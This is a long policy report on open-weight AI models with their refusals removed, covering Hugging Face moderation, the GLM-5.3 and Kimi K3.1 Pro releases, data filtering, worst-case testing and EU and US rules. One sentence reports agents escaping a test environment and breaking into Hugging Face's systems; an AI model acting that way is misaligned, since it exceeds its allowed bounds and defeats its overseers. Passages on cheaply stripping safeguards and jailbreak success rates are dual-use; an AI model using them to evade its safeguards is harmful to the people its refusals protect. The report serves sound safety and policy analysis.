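Hugging Face has a stronger basis for acting here than it does with hacking models. Its policy prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Consent has been a core value of the policy since Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). Security professionals may need attack code for their work, but there is no comparable reason to undress a real person without permission. Hugging Face also runs the servers, so it could require a filter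 on every image Space, though not on a model on someone's own computer.

Hugging Face had a clear rule and controlled the servers, but by June it had still done little moderation. Vague wording therefore can't be the only reason hacking models stay online. The company's enforcement effort probably matters too.

Automated tests could reduce the work involved. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that checks whether a Space can produce such images (*Unmoderated by Design*, project web page, 2026). Public authorities may also apply pressure. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, a French service for reporting illegal online content.

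### The case for hosting safety-removed models

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity expert who objects to distributing these models freely, accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Altered models help more when the parent model often refuses legitimate security work. The unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks, so a security tester doing similar work would gain little from removing its refusals.

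Public models with their safeguards removed are also useful for research. Ma and colleagues used some to measure how merging models affects refusals, and other researchers can download the same models to check the results. If every team had to make its own, results would be harder to compare.

Some users of popular chatbots also complain that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, the American broadcaster NPR reports in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). For example, a nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and a refusal doesn't make any patient safer. Removing almost all refusals fixes this, but the model will then also help someone plan a poisoning.

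Political censorship is a stronger reason to alter some models. Developers can train a model to avoid subjects that a government finds embarrassing, and few people outside that government's reach would call this a safeguard. But removing refusals may not fully undo the censorship, because a model can also answer with propaganda. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes repeated Chinese government talking points. Correcting those answers would take a different kind of training.

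The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". The developer also says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何, but offers no figures.

Most of these arguments support letting people alter models, which doesn't require a public website to distribute the results. Woodward objects to the distribution. A security company can remove a model's refusals and keep the result on its own machines, whereas a public upload also reaches people who couldn't or wouldn't have made it themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further, arguing that the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

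This objection has weakened somewhat since software began to automate the removal of refusals, because more people can now do it privately, though a ready-made download still saves effort. The research argument best supports sharing, but researchers could also get the models through a process that checks who they are.

Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher who has studied how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" and of wanting research into ways to customize models without removing all their safeguards. For example, a derivative could discuss banned political subjects and still refuse to help with a poisoning. That would address the complaint about censorship with much less risk, although testers would have to confirm that the model still refused other harmful requests.

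### What a hub could do

According to the *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, when the company's community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making the model less visible in feeds and trending lists, asking the uploader to make it private, restricting access to its files, or disabling access altogether.

Removal ended access to the page in October, but not to any copies that people had already downloaded. The counts of compressed copies suggest that a popular derivative may survive in other accounts. Users can also organize to save models before a removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users saved more than 5,000 models in 2025 after another hub, Civitai, announced a ban on models of real people. They downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders some time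 before the deletions, which also gave the archivists time to copy the models.

Gated access requires users to accept conditions before downloading a model's files. It deters casual visitors and can leave a record of who asked for access. Gating the hacking model in October would have left it available to anyone who accepted the terms, like the GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader kept it online. Gating would be more effective if Hugging Face checked users' identities or reasons, but a single approved user could still publish an ungated copy.

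GitHub uses a similar restriction for some security code. When people use the site to deliver attacks, GitHub usually puts the code behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. It doesn't try to permanently erase every copy. This suits code that defenders also need, but a login would not stop a patient attacker.

Labels would have made almost no difference in October, because the model's page already advertised its purpose. Hugging Face has a "Not For All Audiences" label that shows visitors a warning they can click through. Other users can propose the label, but Hugging Face tells them to wait for the model's authors to accept it. Someone who wants to disguise a model whose safeguards have been removed has a reason to decline. Labels are most useful to honest uploaders and to developers who might accidentally pick an unsuitable model.

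Requiring uploaders to name the parent model would also have changed little, since the removed model's name already identified GLM-5.3 as its parent. The requirement would help more with a copy that has a neutral name and a blank parent field. Uploaders could still name a false parent, and ancestry tests make too many mistakes to be the only check across millions of models. A sensible compromise might be to require uploaders to name a parent for every derivative, and to test that claim when a model becomes popular or someone reports it.

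A hub that tracks lineage could act on all descendants of a removed model. In October, this would have caught any declared compressed copies, adapters or merges made from the hacking model. It would probably have missed the other models in the table. The Kimi and DeepSeek derivatives belong to different families, and nothing suggests that the remaining GLM-5.3 derivatives were made from the removed model rather than directly from GLM-5.3.

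Taking down every descendant of GLM-5.3 would have removed those two, but also every harmless one. Even the removed model's own descendants might include one that somebody had retrained to refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face could instead hide descendants until someone tests them, which would give their makers a way to get them back online.

Suspending the uploader's account would have had a wider effect than any of these measures except removing the whole family. It would have taken down the gated GLM-5.3 derivative and the Kimi derivative, but not the models from other accounts. It would also have punished the uploader for models that may not have broken the rules, and the uploader could easily have opened a new account.

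In October, Hugging Face could have improved its moderation most directly by searching for other models that advertised the same purpose and reviewing them together. This would have required no ancestry test or new rule. It would have missed disguised models, but the ones Stokel-Walker found were not disguised.

### Nvidia's planned purchase

On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing, reports about $11.9 billion in cash for shareholders and up to $1 billion in equity to retain employees. The deal needs regulatory approval. Both the summary and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) give the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. As of early December, there were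 no reports that the deal had closed.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that users won't need Nvidia's chips or any particular cloud service. Huang also writes that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but doesn't mention models with their safeguards removed or any change to the content policy.

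Nvidia could pay for more moderators and computing power to test popular uploads. But it profits when more people run AI models, which gives it a reason to keep restrictions light. The securities filing includes a warning to investors that governments could restrict open-source models, which could affect the platform, so Nvidia also has some reason to prevent scandals that lead to new laws.

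## The GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro releases: what developers did before publishing weights

Hugging Face can act on a model only after someone uploads it, but the original developer can act earlier. Two Chinese companies did so in the second half of 2026 because their models had become good at hacking. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other people have since published derivatives of both models with the refusals removed, including the GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face took down in October.

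### Two weeks of delay for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights, warning that the model was too capable at finding and exploiting security flaws to release them immediately. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company planned to use the two-week delay to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that only these partners could use the most sensitive exploit features.

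Z.ai had partly caused the problem. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that GLM-5.3 is the older GLM-5.2 with more fine-tuning and the same architecture. Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws in software, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But its ability to turn flaws into working attacks grew more than the company had intended. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures that ability, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations, scored 78%. Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3.

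Z.ai delayed only the weights. Subscribers and paying developers could already use GLM-5.3 on the company's servers. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its plans. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can block requests, ban accounts and fix a weak safeguard for all users at once.

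A two-week gap between a hosted launch and the release of the weights isn't unusual. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after its hosted launch. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT license while those of the 753-billion-parameter version were still unavailable.

Defenders probably gained the most from the delay. Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and the company rates more than 1,000 of them as high or critical. Maintainers could start repairs before attackers had a copy of GLM-5.3 to modify. But the ledger covers Z.ai's models in general, so it doesn't show how many flaws anyone found or fixed in those two weeks. Repairs also protect only the machines whose owners install them.

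Strengthening refusals was a less promising use of the time because, as UK AISI points out, people with a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication. If the company had discovered a serious problem on the fifteenth day, it could have fixed its hosted service and published a better version, but copies of the first version would have stayed on other people's machines.

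### What outside testers found after the release

The first prominent public assessments by outsiders appeared after the weights were available. CAISI, the US testing center, published its assessment on September 17, and Anthropic followed on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

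As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, part of Claude's advantage may come from filters on its developer's servers. But even at the low end of the range, attackers could usually get past the safeguards Z.ai had spent two weeks on, without retraining the model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200.

Vonk also reports that in Anthropic's capability tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations in April, succeeded in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

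The 12% is well below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for ExploitBench, probably because Z.ai's figure includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's comparison, yet it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in when the British and American institutes tested it. Even a 12% success rate is useful to an attacker, who can run the model repeatedly and needs only one success. But if Anthropic tried each of the benchmark's 41 flaws ten times, the 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws.

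In a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic believes models have now crossed a threshold, but four successes are limited evidence for that. A less formal trial is more worrying. A researcher left GLM-5.3 to examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

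Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own models' weights, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. OpenAI, another competitor, had raised the same concern in August, when its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed. In an October 6 essay, summarized in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*, he observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after the weights came out, and argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer, and a month gives attackers little time to plan and carry out an attack and investigators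 little time to trace it.

### Moonshot's cuts to the training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less capable of hacking. When it launched the model in October, it said it didn't want its open weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware a week earlier, so concern about misuse may not have been the only motive. Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

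*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

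To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model received the source code and compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The programs included the Linux kernel and had their usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two other models on the same test.

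| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Developers rarely publish this kind of comparison. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and left it below DeepSeek's model. Without them, it would have been the strongest open-weight model in the table.

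Still, the new training had raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5, leaving about five sixths of the increase. More attempts would help an attacker make up some of the difference. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match what the uncut version does in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may be unable to solve some of them however often it tries.

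One reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot started from an existing model. The announcement on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Another reason is that exploiting a flaw draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. A model that understands how the Linux kernel manages memory can use that knowledge to repair or attack the kernel.

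Moonshot's aim is also relative to other companies' models. It argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that rule, Moonshot is willing to publish models that are better at hacking whenever an American company releases a stronger model, even if defenders haven't caught up.

### Why missing knowledge should outlast a refusal

Removing dangerous material from the training data is still a more promising way to keep a chain of derivative models safe than training the original model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place. If a model never learned how to make a particular toxin, weakening its refusals won't reveal the method.

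Later steps in a chain mostly preserve this gap in knowledge. Compression can't add facts, training an adapter for a friendly tone wouldn't normally teach a model chemistry, and a merge of two models that both lack the knowledge will probably lack it too. In the invented chain that ended in a homework helper, the hobbyist could have removed the refusals just as easily from a model with filtered training data, but that model would have given a student a worse answer to a dangerous question.

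The evidence for filtering pretraining data is strongest in biology. Casper and colleagues cite several studies, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call data curation "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

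Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can give lasting protection when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, or some niche scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering late in training helps only a little, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered from the start.

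Further training can also put the missing knowledge back. GLM-5.3, for example, more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench through fine-tuning alone. That cost far more than $1,200. Z.ai needed so many practice environments that its developers had to use AI agents to help build them. A hobbyist who can weaken a model's refusals probably can't repeat that work, but a well-funded team can.

Only one team has to do this, since everyone further down the chain can download the result. A derivative maker could also merge the filtered model with one that has the missing knowledge, or distill from a stronger teacher. The experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggests that a filter that looks only for openly dangerous text may miss distillation.

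A user may not need to retrain the model, because they can paste a technical manual into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. A capable model can then reason about facts it never memorized. Filtering should therefore help most when the dangerous material is hard to find or when a user wouldn't know what to look for. It should help less with publicly disclosed software flaws, because the descriptions are online and Moonshot supplied the source code and a hint in its own test.

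### Testing the worst derivative in advance

A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish will learn how it behaves with its safeguards intact, but some users will run it without them. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend testing for the worst case before release, which includes privately retraining a copy of the model to cause harm and measuring what it can do.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, provides software for part of this job. It defines the safety gap as

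safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

The researchers used it on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards in several ways, then measured how often the models refused, how well they wrote, and what they could do in biology, chemistry and hacking. Checking the writing matters because a damaged model might stop both refusing and making sense. The gap widened as the models got larger, and removing the safeguards substantially increased the dangerous capabilities a user could reach.

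It makes sense that the gap widens with size. Suppose a small model can answer 20% of a set of dangerous questions correctly and a large one 70%, but safety post-training makes both refuse all but 2%. The intact models would look equally safe in a test, but removing their safeguards would raise the small model's score by 18 points and the large model's by 68. An ordinary refusal test therefore reveals less about the risk of release as models get more capable.

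Better refusals lower a model's score with safeguards, which widens the gap between that score and the one without them. Once anyone can alter the model, the score without safeguards is the one that matters, and filtering lowers it. Moonshot's 81% is closer to a score without safeguards than most published safety figures are, because the company measured whether K3.1 Pro could build working attacks rather than how often it refused to.

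Worst-case tests can also show that a filter has failed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of its open-weight gpt-oss models, by Wallace and colleagues, found one form of data filtering ineffective. They contrast this result with the successes in biology and suspect that the details of how developers filter matter a great deal. It is hard to tell which details matter because companies often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

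A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing the problem could mean retraining the model from scratch. Two weeks before publication, the developer has enough time to cancel or postpone the release, but not to retrain the model.

Other people may eventually make a worse derivative than any the developer can make in its laboratory, because they can keep trying for years with better methods, more data and newer software around the model. A reassuring result therefore gives only a lower limit on what future derivatives could do, so it makes sense for the developer to leave a margin. An alarming result is easier to interpret, since someone outside the company could presumably make a similar derivative.

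### The benefits of releasing the weights

Open release has security benefits as well as risks. Earlier in 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the problem it describes is real, because people investigating an attack have to ask about attacks.

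Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old programs that few security experts look at. They can do this on their own machines without sending private code to an AI company. UK AISI adds that users can rely on an open model for years, because its developer can't change or withdraw their copy. The institute's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work, and outsiders could study DeepSeek's R1 closely only because the company had published it.

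Open models can also be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far in the test than the others. A small charity could afford to check its systems with V4-Pro, but attackers pay the same low prices.

Some of these benefits don't require public weights. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model, which it could do on its own servers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Vetted access could also have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had been selected. It works less well for organizations that are too small or obscure for an AI company to vet, or that can't send their data to outside servers.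 Researchers who want to study how the model works internally would still need the weights.

### How much time withholding weights gains

If open models always catch up, keeping a strong model's weights private only delays the spread of its abilities. UK AISI estimated this delay for hacking by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model with the most similar results, and counting the months between their releases.

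On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. In the attack on the simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

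The longer figure is less certain because it comes from only a few simulated networks. UK AISI also didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so a skilled user might have found a smaller gap. The estimate applies only to hacking. Across a wider range of abilities, Bengio and colleagues put open models 3 to 12 months behind.

GLM-5.3 roughly fits the estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by early September anyone could download a model that came close to it in Anthropic's tests. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of less than five months over users of open weights. That is about ten times as long as Z.ai's two weeks, and Anthropic's partners used the time to find thousands of flaws.

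A company that normally publishes its weights would gain less by stopping alone. Withholding a model delays access only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. If Moonshot had never released K3.1 Pro, people who wanted an open model for hacking could have used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which was already available and scored higher on Moonshot's own test. If all the leading open-weight developers withheld their weights together, the delay might last much longer than four to seven months. UK AISI's figures can't be used to estimate how much longer, because they come from a period when several of those developers kept publishing.

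## Legal duties for people who modify a model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that their changes can make a model more capable or compromise its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. The European Union and several American states have nonetheless aimed their rules mainly at companies that train large models.

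### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This applies whether or not they charge for the model, and wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train, which is roughly what a model with one billion parameters needs. Models that took more than 10²⁵ operations fall by default into a stricter category, called systemic risk.

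The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the European Commission (2025) compares computing power:

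compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing power on a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach it today. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

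The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider always counts as work on the same model. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, so the two would legally count as the same model, however much computing power the training took.

### A worked example

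Suppose a company used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A modifier would have to use more than 10²⁴ operations to become a provider. A hobbyist now fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens. The Commission suggests estimating the computing power as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The hobbyist's fine-tuning takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 200,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the hobbyist would need about 21 trillion tokens. If the hobbyist couldn't estimate the original training compute, the threshold would drop to about 3.3 × 10²², which is still about 7,000 times too high.

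This is a poor way to catch lost safeguards, because removing refusals takes very little training. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional report's estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is far less than a third of the cost of training a large model.

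The Commission could try to act anyway. The one-third test is only an indication, and someone who removes the refusals from a very capable model has arguably changed its systemic risk. But in its FAQ, the Commission treats the compute threshold as determining when a modifier becomes a provider, and says most fine-tuning won't qualify. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

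A hobbyist may have another defense. The Act covers models that people supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and an unpaid upload under a pseudonym may not count as commercial activity.

### Whether the steps in a chain add up

The Commission's section on downstream modifiers has no rule for adding up the work of several people. Suppose three companies modify the model from the example in turn, and each uses 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the original amount, so none reaches the 10²⁴ threshold alone. If their operations were added together, the second company would pass the threshold and become a provider, even though it used no more computation than the first.

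"Original model" is also ambiguous in a chain. If it means the immediate parent, and the parent's total includes all earlier training, the threshold rises with each generation. It would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the second company and 1.4 × 10²⁴ for the third.

This could matter to companies that do a lot of training on other companies' models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, would be the EU provider of Composer 2 if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train Kimi K2.5. For models whose safeguards have been removed, adding up the steps would make almost no difference, because reaching the threshold would take more than 200,000 rounds of the hobbyist's fine-tuning.

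To decide whether a merged model passes 10²⁵ operations, the Commission counts the training of every model that went into it. For a distilled student, it counts the computing power used to generate the training data, unless the data is public, but not the teacher's training. A small student can therefore stay far below 10²⁵ even if its teacher was far above. The Commission can still place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category because of what it can do.

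### Duties and open-source exemptions

A modifier who becomes a provider must document the modification, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the stricter duties for such models.

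Open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Provider of an open-source model | Provider of any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
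| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents, security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights as well as information about its architecture and use, and the license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The information about use must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so an app maker who picks an exempt model should still find some guidance, as long as later uploads include it.

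A license doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate license. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These developers could lose the exemption for those models. A provider can, however, verify users' identities before a download without losing open-source status, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly.

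### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

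The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Publicly known enforcement has since concerned large companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the first enforcement test in October, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There are no reports of action against anyone who modified another developer's model.

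The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third test, though it has said its approach may change as modifications use more computing power. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to many of the parent models in this report, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

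California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶, but the law appears to cover only developers that themselves used, or plan to use, that much computing power. It therefore probably doesn't cover the hobbyist in the example, who used about 20 million times less.

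New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also targets large frontier developers. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

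A small modifier falls outside all three laws, even one who deliberately removes a model's refusals. So does a model hub as a host, because the duties apply to developing a model, not distributing one. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face wouldn't obviously change this. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million a year, so it could be covered for a sufficiently large model of its own, but that wouldn't make it the developer of models that other people upload.

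### A congressional report on undisclosed origins

In a joint report of November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees consider chains of models from the buyer's side. They write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", each with the original's behavior and no disclosure of the model's origin. They compare this to the Chinese telecom equipment that American carriers later had to remove at great expense, and argue that derivatives are much harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower.

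The committees began the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July. According to the House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined the models' training data, possible unauthorized distillation and how companies acquire the models.

Composer 2 is their clearest case of an undisclosed origin, because its Chinese base model was publicly known only after an outside developer identified it. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers, and one of them summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither of these other two companies had paid a Chinese developer, so there were no invoices or contracts to trace, which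 makes such use hard to count. But both could tell investigators what they used, which the app maker in the invented chain could not have done.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. One group is headed "Know What Is Running". The proposals that most clearly fit it are a standard for documenting a model's provenance and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product to help buyers trace where they came from. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and keep them out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. There are no reports that Congress had acted on these proposals by early December.

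Requiring a bill of materials would have forced Anysphere to name Kimi K2.5. The requirement would help less when a product is built on a neutral-looking copy with a blank parent field, because a company can't list an ancestor it doesn't know about. It would at least give the company a reason to ask where the model came from, or to choose one with a clear history, and ancestry tests could check some of the answers.

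The focus on China also limits the proposals. Cisco and the company VAIL found that a model's national label can show which developer is accountable and which country's law applies, but not what the model was built from. Anyone drafting a ban on Chinese models would have to decide whether Composer 2, an American company's product, counts as one. Many Llama and Mistral models have also had their safeguards removed, and they raise the same safety problem as a Qwen model without safeguards.

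### Licenses that pass restrictions along

Licenses can bind people who modify a model even when these laws don't. Some, like Google's Gemma license, forbid certain uses and require anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

Xu and colleagues found that most such restrictions disappear from view within a few steps. Relabeling a derivative with a permissive license doesn't cancel the earlier terms, because what people may do with a model depends on its license files and notices rather than the label on its page.

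Usually only the developer that granted the license can enforce it, by complaining to the hub or suing. Someone harmed by a derivative isn't a party to the license and normally can't enforce it. To act, the developer has to find the derivative, identify the account behind it, and establish a legal claim. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who never saw or accepted the terms.

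Many developers don't restrict how their models are used. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT license, which allows any use, so Z.ai would have no license claim against someone who turned the model into a hacking tool.

Under EU law, the Commission accepts open-source licenses that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular users. A ban on cyberattacks would probably meet these conditions. Gemma's ban on sexually explicit content is harder to defend on those grounds, at least where it covers fiction about adults.

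### Who knows enough, and who can still act

Responsibility makes most sense for someone who knows about a problem, or could easily find out, and can still do something about it. The people in a fine-tuning chain differ a lot in what they know or could easily find out, and in what they can still do.

| Party | What they usually know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
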